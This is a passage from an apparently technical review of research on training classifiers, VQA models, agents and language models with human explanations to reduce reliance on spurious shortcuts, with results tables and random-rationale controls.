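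The penalty needed few annotations. The tiny images could be classified by either of two rules, and without the penalty the network always learned the one about matching corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made it switch to the other rule, and 50 were enough if every training batch included marked images. It is easiest to get by with so few annotations when the cue is always in the same place, as the corners are. The result is therefore weaker evidence about text, where the misleading words can be different in every example.

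Ross and colleagues also tested a version of the method without annotations. They trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second network under the penalty, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the baseline accuracy, though some later ones began to use the squares again. The procedure yields several models that use different evidence, and an expert must choose the one that relies on the best evidence. Choosing by accuracy on data that still contained the cue would have wrongly favored the first network.

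### A larger decoy

The original Decoy MNIST was too easy to show which methods were good and which were bad. Heo and colleagues built a version in which the decoy fills one half of the image, chosen at random, and the digit fills the other. At test time the decoy corresponds to a wrong digit. They compared the gradient penalty with the perturbation methods they had analyzed theoretically.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst digit (%) |
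|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Random perturbations | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Search for the worst perturbation | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Guaranteed bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Bounds plus gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 |

Random perturbations did badly, as the theory predicts when hundreds of irrelevant pixels all carry the label. The gradients help explain why the combinations did so well. Under the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had weakened the network's response to both. With guaranteed bounds, the decoy's gradient was far larger, 6.7, but only a twentieth of the digit's. The bounds preserved the response to the digit but did not fully suppress the response to the decoy.

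Heo and colleagues also trained a small transformer on these images with a penalty on attributions computed from its attention weights. Average accuracy rose from 10% to 19%, but accuracy on the worst digit stayed at 8.1%. On the same architecture, searching for the worst perturbation raised the average to 64.6%. The result comes from only one small network, but it supports the suspicion that a model can keep using a shortcut even as its attention moves away from it.

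These results depended on well-chosen settings. Reducing the size of the perturbations from 3 to 0.1 cut the accuracy of the search-plus-penalty combination from 96.9% to 58.5%. Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images whose decoys were also wrong, so they could tell from the validation score which settings had removed the shortcut. Developers who don't know what the shortcut is can't build such a validation set.

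### Wrong marks and misleading heat maps

Marking a cue can help for reasons unrelated to what the marks mean. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, which compares six methods on Decoy MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. Four of the methods penalize attributions on the marked square. Each computes attributions differently, using input gradients, Grad-CAM (a coarse heat map from inside a convolutional network), influence functions (which use second derivatives), or contextual decomposition (which follows a region's contribution through the layers). A fifth method rewards attributions on the object itself. The sixth adds copies of the training images with the marked pixels randomized.

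On the clothing images, the network scored 58.3% when trained on labels alone and 89.1% when there were no squares in the data. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over the labels-only score with three kinds of annotation. Half marks covered only the top half of the relevant region, and arbitrary marks covered a patch that contained neither the square nor the garment.

| Method | Correct marks | Half marks | Arbitrary marks |
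|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Penalty on influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Reward for looking at the object | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Randomized copies | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

The penalty on input gradients produced a large gain with correct marks and almost none with meaningless ones, as it should. With contextual decomposition, meaningless marks produced two-thirds of the gain that correct marks did. On the digits they produced nearly all of it, 17.8 points out of 18.2, so most of the benefit can't have come from the annotator's information. When the marks were correct, randomizing the marked pixels worked about as well as the best penalties, which suggests that a simple repair of the data can be enough once someone has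 located the cue.

The reward method is the closest to ordinary highlighting. It raised accuracy on the digits from 78.9% to 96.6%, but on the clothing it helped only when the marks covered just half the garment. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region is too weak to overcome the cue. The odd result with half the garment marked suggests the method was also unstable.

They also introduced a "wrong reason" score, the share of the marked region where an attribution exceeds a threshold. On the digits, penalizing input gradients lowered the score from 23.1% to zero when the score was computed from input gradients. It fell only from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM, and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME, which perturbs parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Test accuracy had recovered completely, so either the remaining attributions were misleading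 or the network still had some harmless sensitivity to the square. Either way, the attribution a method trains on is a poor measure of whether the method worked.

For cues of this kind, the penalty on input gradients needed only a few dozen marked images out of 60,000. Four of the six methods could also repair a network that had already trained on the squares for 50 epochs (passes through the data).

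### Cues that nobody planted

Both groups also used real photographs with known cues that nobody had added for the experiment. The most successful case was a set of plant leaves photographed in a laboratory, where networks had learned to recognize disease partly from the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues marked the backgrounds as irrelevant and tested on images with the background replaced by a uniform color. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 54.8% with labels only to 80.1% with bounds plus the gradient penalty. This test favors any method that ignores the background, since it removes the same region the annotators marked, and there were no photographs from outside the laboratory to check the result. Still, it shows that annotations can reduce reliance on a cue that wasn't added artificially, at least in a case where the cue was separate from the leaf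 and annotators could mark one without the other.

The skin-cancer task was harder. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images show a colored patch beside the lesion, and none of the cancerous ones do. A network can therefore learn to use the patch to classify a lesion as benign. The table gives the accuracy Heo and colleagues reported for each group of images, and its last column averages the two groups without patches.

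| Training method | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Cancerous (%) | Average without patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Search for the worst perturbation | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Heo and colleagues emphasize accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 55.9% to 67.5% with search plus the gradient penalty. But networks trained with the defenses mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, recognizing more of the unpatched benign lesions but missing more cancers. On images without patches, where a network has to rely on the lesion itself, average accuracy hardly changed, and the differences were within the variation between runs. Discouraging use of the patch did little to improve the networks' ability to tell cancers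 from benign lesions.

The networks also still used the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in the patched images, accuracy on them fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the search method and from 99.6% to 82.5% for bounds plus the gradient penalty. The figures varied widely between runs, and painting over a patch may itself disturb a network, but drops this large suggest that much of the reliance remained.

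Friedrich and colleagues had no more success with a larger version of the collection. On a test set without the patched images, a network trained on labels alone scored 88.4%, and none of the six methods did better. Several of them did lower the wrong-reason score, which Friedrich and colleagues count as an improvement in the explanations. The penalty on Grad-CAM lowered it most, from 35.2% to 0.9% measured by Grad-CAM and from 63.6% to 34.7% measured by LIME, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. After the gradient penalty had discouraged use of the patches, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, another possible shortcut that nobody had marked. The linear example with bullet points predicts this kind of shift, and an experiment with a single planted cue would not have revealed it.

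### Explanations that never mention the cue

In all these image experiments, the marks indicated which parts of the image the model should ignore or use. A free-text explanation usually gives the evidence for the label and doesn't mention the shortcut. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested whether such explanations are enough to reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to write an explanation and then the label, using explanations written by people who didn't know about the cues.

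The researchers planted each cue by selecting which examples to train on. For sentence length, for example, they chose 500 texts with one label that were all longer than the median and 500 with the other label that were all shorter, so length predicted the label perfectly even though every text was genuine. The other main cues were a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters of texts that a computer had grouped by similarity. People would struggle to notice the cluster cue. The 500 test examples were not selected this way.

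The four tasks were ComVE, where the model picks the more sensible of two sentences; CREAK, where it judges whether a claim is true; e-SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another; and SBIC, where it decides whether a social media post is offensive. The table gives the accuracy of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four cues. The last column shows how many points smaller the drop in accuracy caused by the cues was with explanations.

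| Task | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Cue, labels only | Cue, explanations | Reduction in drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 1.2 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 9.1 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 15.4 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 6.5 |

The gains on CREAK and e-SNLI are substantial. The last column overstates the gains on SBIC and ComVE, because explanations lowered accuracy even without the cue, which left less room for it to fall. With the cue present, explanations raised accuracy by 2.5 points on SBIC and not at all on ComVE. The problem is worse for small models. On ComVE without the cue, explanations cut the accuracy of Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, from 79.2% to 52.4%, barely above chance. The drop caused by the cue then shrank from 29.9 points to 1.3, even though Ada did poorly at the task.

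For this reason, accuracy better shows how the benefit varied with model size. Averaged over the tasks and the four cues, explanations raised accuracy by 1.8 points for Ada (2.7 billion parameters), 5.1 for Babbage (6.7 billion), 8.4 for Curie (13 billion) and 6.3 for Davinci (175 billion). Ludan and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. The smallest model did gain least, but by these figures the benefit peaked at Curie. Without a cue, explanations reduced accuracy less in larger models, by an average of 13.2 points for Ada and fewer than two for Davinci.

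When the planted cue was length, the cue most relevant to reward models, explanations helped much more on CREAK than on SBIC. On CREAK, they raised Davinci's accuracy from 60.4% to 80.2% and lowered the correlation between its predictions and the cue from 0.85 to 0.33. On SBIC, accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.4%, and the correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.67.

The contrast was even sharper for cues specific to one dataset. In e-SNLI, where the cue was words referring to women, explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. In SBIC, where the cue was a username in the post, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 38.3% with explanations, and the correlation with the cue stayed above 0.9. Ludan and colleagues suggest that a single "@" sign is too easy to pick up. The explanations may also be part of the problem. In the example that introduces the method, the explanation for a harmless post is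 only that it implies nothing offensive, which a model can write just by checking for a username.

### Weaker cues and weaker explanations

Cues in real data rarely predict the label perfectly, so Ludan and colleagues also varied the correlation between cue and label, using the text clusters on e-SNLI. At a correlation of 1, explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 79.8%. At 0.9 they raised it from 81.0% to 86.8%, and at 0.8 from 84.2% to 87.0%. At 0.6 they lowered it from 85.8% to 82.8%, and at 0.2 from 91.4% to 86.8%. With four times as much training data, explanations raised accuracy by more at a correlation of 1, but still lowered it by 4.6 points at 0.2.

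Preference data tend to be at the weak end of this range. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs, and neither position in the pair is favored, the correlation between length and the label is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At that strength, the model trained only on labels relied on the cue slightly less than the one trained with explanations. A weak cue matters more in a reward model than in a classifier, because policy training can turn a weak preference into a strong one. But these experiments give no evidence that explanations would remove the reward model's reliance on such a cue.

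Ludan and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by shuffling them among training examples with the same label, so that each explanation agreed with the label but was unrelated to the text. Across three cues on CREAK and e-SNLI, genuine explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points and shuffled ones by 2.85. Roughly a quarter of the benefit therefore did not depend on the explanations being relevant. They suggest that the extra writing may distract the model from the cue, but they did not test this. The remaining three-quarters is good evidence that relevant content helps against a strong cue.

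Ludan and colleagues also tested machine-written explanations. They gave GPT-3 ten human examples and prompted it to write explanations for the rest of the training set, supplying the correct label each time. Training on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Using GPT-3 makes the method much cheaper. The results also suggest that most of the benefit came from pointing the model to relevant evidence that GPT-3 could already identify, rather than from knowledge that only the annotators had.

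### When an explanation decides between equally good features

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied agents that, unlike a fine-tuned language model, started with no knowledge of their task or of language. The agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards. Each agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out.

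During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Agents trained on rewards alone mostly chose by color, the easiest feature to see.

Other agents also had to predict explanations, which the simulation generated from templates. Each agent's explanations mentioned only one feature, for example texture but never color or shape. The explanations did not change the rewards, and the agents didn't need them during the test. The agents chose according to the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time.

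The three groups of agents predicted explanations of the same form that differed only in the feature they named, so extra training on language can't by itself explain why the groups showed three different patterns of choice. Each condition had only three training runs, but the effect is large. This experiment is closer to a reward model's situation than the one with gray squares, because the rewards alone gave the agents no reason to prefer one feature over another.

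Lampinen and colleagues ran further controls on related tasks, though not on this one. Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms gave no benefit. With explanations that described objects in the current room regardless of what the agent was doing, agents learned more slowly on the basic task and did not learn harder ones. Giving agents the explanations as input, without asking them to predict the explanations, did not help either. Training agents to reconstruct the images they saw was also not enough. Reconstruction supplies more information than a sentence but doesn't identify what matters for the task.

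The explanations that worked named a single feature, never contradicted one another, and used words that applied only to that feature. Human critiques of chatbot responses are seldom so clear. For example, an annotator might prefer an answer because it is "more detailed", but that phrase describes useful content and padding equally well, and a reward model could learn to predict it from length alone.

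## Experiments that replace human rationales with random ones

A classifier trained with human highlights may do better than one trained only on labels because it learns from the highlights which words matter. But an explanation loss also changes training in ways that don't depend on which words people marked. It competes with the label loss, so the model fits the training labels less closely, and it may add noise that slows memorization. Either effect can raise accuracy on new data, especially when labels are few or the test data reverses a pattern in the training data.

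A random-rationale control separates these effects. Experimenters keep the data, the loss and its weight the same, and change only which parts of the input are marked. The gap between random rationales and none measures the effect of the procedure itself, and the gap between human and random rationales measures what the annotators' choices add. Friedrich and colleagues used arbitrary marks as a control of this kind for planted cues, and Ludan and colleagues used shuffled explanations. The share of the benefit that came from the rationales' content ranged from little to most, depending on the method. The best-known dispute over such a control concerns answering questions about images.

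### The claim for HINT

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. It can often guess the answer without using the image, for example by answering "yellow" whenever the question is about the color of bananas. The VQA-CP benchmark makes such guesses fail by giving each type of question different common answers in the training and test sets. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer might be tennis in the training set and volleyball in the test set.

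Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make a model rely on the image by training it on human attention maps. To produce these maps, people had received a question and a blurred image, and had sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. Maps existed for 40,554 pairs of images and questions, about 6% of the data. The model divides an image into regions that are likely to contain objects. HINT gives each region r the importance score

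αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂o/∂Pᵣᵢ,

where o is the model's score for the correct answer and the Pᵣᵢ are the numbers that describe the region. It then ranks the regions by α and compares the result with their ranking in the human map. Each pair in the wrong order adds the difference between its two α values to the loss. Only the order counts, because gradients and human maps have no common scale.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights gave 39.37%, which was no improvement. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that later layers can ignore whatever the attention selects. When they hid regions one at a time, the resulting changes in the model's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. HINT also raised the correlation between the gradients and the human maps from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju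 and colleagues concluded that the model had become right for the right reasons.

The results by question type leave room for doubt. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 45.21% to 67.27%, but it fell slightly on questions about numbers and rose by only 2.9 points on the rest. The original yes/no score was worse than chance because the model had learned patterns that did not hold in the test data. Anything that weakened those patterns could have raised the score, even if the model still relied on the wrong parts of the input.

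### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this possibility in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They retrained HINT and a related method, SCR, which penalizes a model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. They replaced the human importance scores with either inverted scores, which favored the irrelevant regions, or random scores. One random version kept the same scores throughout training, and another drew new ones for every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent on VQA-CPv2, the version of the benchmark they used, and on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same between training and test.

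| Importance scores | SCR, VQA-CPv2 test | HINT, VQA-CPv2 test | HINT, VQA-CPv2 training | HINT, VQAv2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Human | 49.1 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 49.2 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 49.1 | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| Random, redrawn | 49.2 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, no version of either method differed significantly from the others. The human version of HINT got the same result, right or wrong, as the random and irrelevant versions on 90% to 92% of questions, compared with 84% for the baseline. The human maps therefore made no measurable contribution to the eight-point gain.

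Shrestha and colleagues attributed it to regularization. The extra loss made the model fit its training data less well, so it relied less on which answers were common. This helps when the common answers change and hurts when they don't, as the last column shows. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement on VQAv2, but they had continued to train on examples without maps. When Shrestha and colleagues trained only on examples with maps, accuracy on VQAv2 fell.

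They then stopped using maps and added a loss that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%. This is strong evidence that the gain doesn't require information about images, but the mechanism remains unclear. If an answer is correct with probability q and the new loss has weight λ, the score that minimizes the combined loss is q/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, every score is halved and the ranking of the answers stays the same. A perfectly trained network would therefore give the same answers as before, so the gain must depend on how the actual network differs from a perfectly trained one.

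The human maps did have some effect on the gradients. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones. By this measure, HINT grounded 30% of its correct answers and SCR 20%, both more than with random or irrelevant regions. The improvement in grounding was too small to affect accuracy on the test.

### The reply from VisFIS

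In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted the criticism of the earlier methods and looked for one that would pass the random control. Their method adds four terms to the label loss. The table shows how a model using each term alone performed on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, when the common answers changed between training and test.

| Added term | What it trains the model to do | Accuracy (%) |
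|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8 |
| Sufficiency | Answer correctly from the important regions alone | 40.9 |
| Uncertainty | Favor no answer when only unimportant regions are visible | 38.3 |
| Invariance | Have gradients of zero on the unimportant regions | 38.9 |
| Alignment | Match its gradients to the marked importance | 41.6 |
| All four | – | 43.8 |
| All four, random marks | – | 33.3 |

VisFIS did worse with random marks than with no marks, including on two datasets of real images, so the content of the marks clearly mattered. This control is harsh, however, because random marks can train the model to be uncertain when the relevant region is in full view, which would do harm by itself. The better comparison is with the strongest method that used no marks, which VisFIS beat by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. Only the VQA-HAT marks recorded where people had looked.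 The others came from exact object outlines or from the programs that generated the questions, so the largest gains came from cleaner marks than annotators usually provide.

Part of the gain from the sufficiency term also did not depend on the marks. Training the model to answer from random subsets of regions raised accuracy to 39.1%, a gain more than half as large as the one the term gave with correct marks.

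Ying and colleagues also tested when an explanation's match with human marks indicates a correct answer. They measured each explanation's faithfulness to the model's behavior by removing or keeping the regions it ranked highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the match was perfect and about 12.5% of the time when it was worst. Among unfaithful explanations, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. Their measures of right reasoning also did not help predict which models would do well when the common answers changed. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under the change, compared with 0.85 when the measures were added.

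The later paper *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) checked whether models relied on the relevant part of the image when they answered correctly. On VQA-CPv2, the kind of model used for HINT answered 14% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly with bad grounding. On a version of VQA-HAT with changed answers, taken from the VisFIS work, the figures were 12% and 34%. Higher accuracy on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to use the relevant part of the image. The random control shows that VisFIS used the information in the marks, but a model could use that information and still answer many questions through shortcuts.

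Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed too. The same kind of model scored 16% on this test, and 64% after training on inputs that always described the relevant objects accurately. The obstacle seems to have been unreliable visual input, which marking would not have fixed.

### Random highlights in text

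Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, applied the random control to attention supervision in text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, two pretrained language models often used as classifiers, with five losses for comparing attention with highlights. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect hate speech, and decide whether a comment was for or against something. For the control, they picked as many random words as people had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted words where possible. In some short texts, the "random" words were all the words people had left unmarked.

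The table shows BERT's F1 scores after training on full-length film reviews. Each supervised score is an average over the five losses. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing between two equally common labels scores about 0.5. Yelp reviews of local businesses serve as an out-of-distribution test.

| Training reviews | Film, labels only | Film, human | Film, random | Yelp, labels only | Yelp, human | Yelp, random |
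|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 500 reviews, human highlights raised the Yelp score by 0.23 and random words raised it by 0.21, so the gain is weak evidence that human highlights help a model generalize. Spreading attention evenly over all the words gave no improvement, so the benefit seems to require a target that singles out some words, even if they are the wrong ones.

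Human highlights did better than random words in some cases. DeBERTa, trained on 500 posts from the hate-speech data, averaged 0.65 with human highlights, 0.51 with random words and 0.39 with labels only. With all 14,102 posts, human highlights and random words both gave about 0.72. The stance data are weak evidence because their test set contained only 21 comments.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that attention supervision works mostly by adding noise that prevents overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorizing individual examples. Models without attention supervision began memorizing after about 70 to 100 training steps, but models with either kind of attention supervision did not, and their loss curves were similar. The result fits the noise explanation, though it doesn't prove that the same effect caused the gains on real labels.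 Some of those gains may also reflect poor tuning of the baseline. For BERT with 100 short film-review excerpts, an automatic search chose a learning rate for the label-only model that was at least 200 times smaller than any it chose for the supervised ones.

### Planted punctuation

The content of the highlights mattered more when the data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and, in some of them, ended the sentences of positive reviews with exclamation points and those of negative reviews with question marks. They then tested the models on reviews with the opposite punctuation (flipped cues) and on unmodified reviews. The table gives BERT's F1 scores with the squared-error loss.

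| Reviews with planted cue | Flipped, labels only | Flipped, random | Flipped, human | Unmodified, labels only | Unmodified, random | Unmodified, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The last row shows the clearest gain. When three-quarters of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT learned little about sentiment from labels alone, and highlighting random words hardly helped. Human highlights brought its score on unmodified reviews almost back to normal. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so both kinds of supervision drew attention away from it. That was evidently not enough, and the human highlights probably helped by pointing to words that the model could use instead.

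The highlights taught the model to recognize sentiment, but it still mostly followed the punctuation. Even the best flipped score, 0.27, was well below chance. In the 75% condition, the model scored 0.83 when the punctuation was normal and 0.01 when it was misleading.

The squared-error loss was also the most favorable case for BERT. Averaged over all five losses, the flipped score with 25% planted cues was 0.16 with human highlights and 0.09 with random words. DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. With the absolute-error loss and 75% planted cues, it scored 0.05 with labels only, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human highlights, though the last figure varied greatly between the three runs. Giving the explanation loss more weight reduced reliance further, but only with human highlights. As with the gradient penalty, results on ordinary validation data would give no reason to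 choose the higher weight, since every BERT model scored 0.99 or more on reviews with the cue.

### Whether models use the highlighted words

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to measure which words the models relied on. SHAP estimates each word's contribution from how the output changes when words are hidden. They scored agreement with the human highlights as the chance that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, so 0.5 means no relation. For BERT on the full set of short film-review excerpts, one of the losses raised attention agreement from 0.49 to 0.83, but SHAP agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.61. DeBERTa on hate speech was an exception, with SHAP agreement rising from 0.57 to as much as 0.75 with human highlights. But random words raised it to 0.74, so the highlights themselves were not the cause.

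SHAP may be too insensitive to detect some changes. In the test with 75% planted punctuation, human highlights raised BERT's score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so the model must have been using different evidence, yet SHAP agreement rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) compared several attributions on models that learned sentiment from short film-review excerpts. They supervised either the attention in the top layer or attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers. They then checked the models with ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the network and were not used in training. The table gives agreement with the highlights in percent, where 50 means no relation, and F1 on two out-of-distribution tests, averaged over 15 runs. In the last two rows,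 the models had to keep the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value.

| Supervision | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1, full film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

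Ordinary attention supervision greatly changed the top layer's attention but barely changed the other attributions. The loss measured only the top layer's attention, so the model could reduce it while still using other words through the lower layers. The model still did slightly better on new kinds of reviews, mainly because fewer training runs went badly. Strict supervision of rollout made the model rely much more on the highlighted words by every measure, but it lowered accuracy on both tests.

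These results go against the usual explanation, that highlights improve generalization by making a model rely on the words people chose. The models that improved barely changed what they relied on, and those that did change performed worse, perhaps because the highlights were too incomplete to rely on so heavily. But none of these tests contained a known strong shortcut, so they do not rule out the kind of benefit seen with planted punctuation.

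### Random words as explanations

Free-text explanations can also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. Other language models supplied both the ratings and the explanations. Across six datasets and all three qualities, training on the explanations lowered the loss on the test ratings. Models trained only on ratings often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations remained stable.

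Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random sequences of words. Genuine explanations worked better, but most of the random versions still beat training on ratings alone. The task is similar to a reward model's, so a reward model trained on critiques could likewise improve on held-out preferences partly because it has more text to predict. Training another copy on critiques shuffled between examples would measure how much of the gain comes from the extra text.

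## Tests on shortcuts that occur naturally in text datasets

To test models on naturally occurring shortcuts, researchers first have to find the shortcuts in a dataset and then build tests in which they give the wrong answer. They have done this most thoroughly for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, a hypothesis that reuses most of the premise's words usually follows from it. A model can therefore do well on SNLI by counting shared words, but that method would wrongly conclude that "The doctor paid the lawyer" entails "The lawyer paid the doctor".

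### How to measure reliance on a shortcut nobody planted

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, searched the SNLI training data for features that accompany one label more often than chance would explain. Suppose a label makes up a third of the data, and a share p of the n examples with some feature have that label. The usual statistic is then

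z = (p − 1/3) / √(2/(9n)).

A feature counted as a shortcut if its z was above 2, and SNLI had 3,496 such features. The highest z, 140, was for word overlap, meaning that at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The word "sleeping" was correlated with contradiction (z = 81) and "outside" with entailment (z = 78). A large z shows that a correlation is real, but the correlation may still be weak. If 40% of the examples with a feature have the label, z is about 4 for 900 examples and about 42 for 90,000.

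The next step was to split the test set into a hard subset, where an example's shortcuts point to a wrong label, and an easy subset, where they point to the right one. Examples with conflicting shortcuts went into neither. The gap between a model's accuracy on the two subsets measures its reliance on shortcuts. Both subsets come from the same source as the training data, so an unfamiliar kind of text can't explain the gap. But the subsets are small, with 333 hard examples and only 76 easy ones. A related subset, SNLI-hard, contains the test examples that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis.

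Challenge sets consist of examples that experts wrote or edited to expose a shortcut. In HANS, the hypotheses reuse the premise's words, but only half of them follow from it, so a model that always predicts entailment from word overlap scores 50%. For CAD, another challenge set, people edited sentence pairs to change the label. Researchers also test on whole datasets from other sources, such as MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. A gain on MNLI doesn't show which shortcut, if any, the model has dropped.

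These tests can give different results. Across the experiments of Ross, Peters and Marasović, the effect of explanations on HANS correlated at only 0.27 with their effect on CAD. Their effect on SNLI-hard correlated at 0.89 with their effect on the ordinary test set, so a gain on a hard subset may be mostly a general gain in accuracy.

### Writing explanations with little data and with more

The experiments covered two sizes of each of three language model families, BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. One version of each model was trained only on the labels. The other was trained to self-rationalize, which means predicting the label and then generating an explanation, using the human explanations in e-SNLI, a dataset built on SNLI. The table shows how many points the explanations added to accuracy on the hard subset, averaged over five runs. A dash marks a change of roughly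 a point or less.

| Model | 1,000 examples | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | – | – | −4.5 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| BART-large | +2.0 | +1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| T5-base | – | −2.9 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| T5-large | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT2-medium | +3.6 | +3.1 | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 | – |
| GPT2-large | +3.6 | – | +2.6 | – | −2.0 | – |

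Explanations helped four of the six models when there were 1,000 training examples and none of them when there were 50,000 or more. They hurt performance mainly on examples where shortcuts fail. For BART-base with 10,000 examples, explanations lowered the score by 0.9 points on the ordinary test set and by 4.5 points on the hard subset. Ross, Peters and Marasović conclude that this kind of training can make a model rely more on spurious features.

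All of the models still relied heavily on word overlap. Trained on labels only, they scored between 50% and 64% on HANS, where a model that relied entirely on overlap would score 50%. Explanations raised GPT2-large's score by two to three points at every training set size, but lowered T5-base's by two to five points at every size except the largest.

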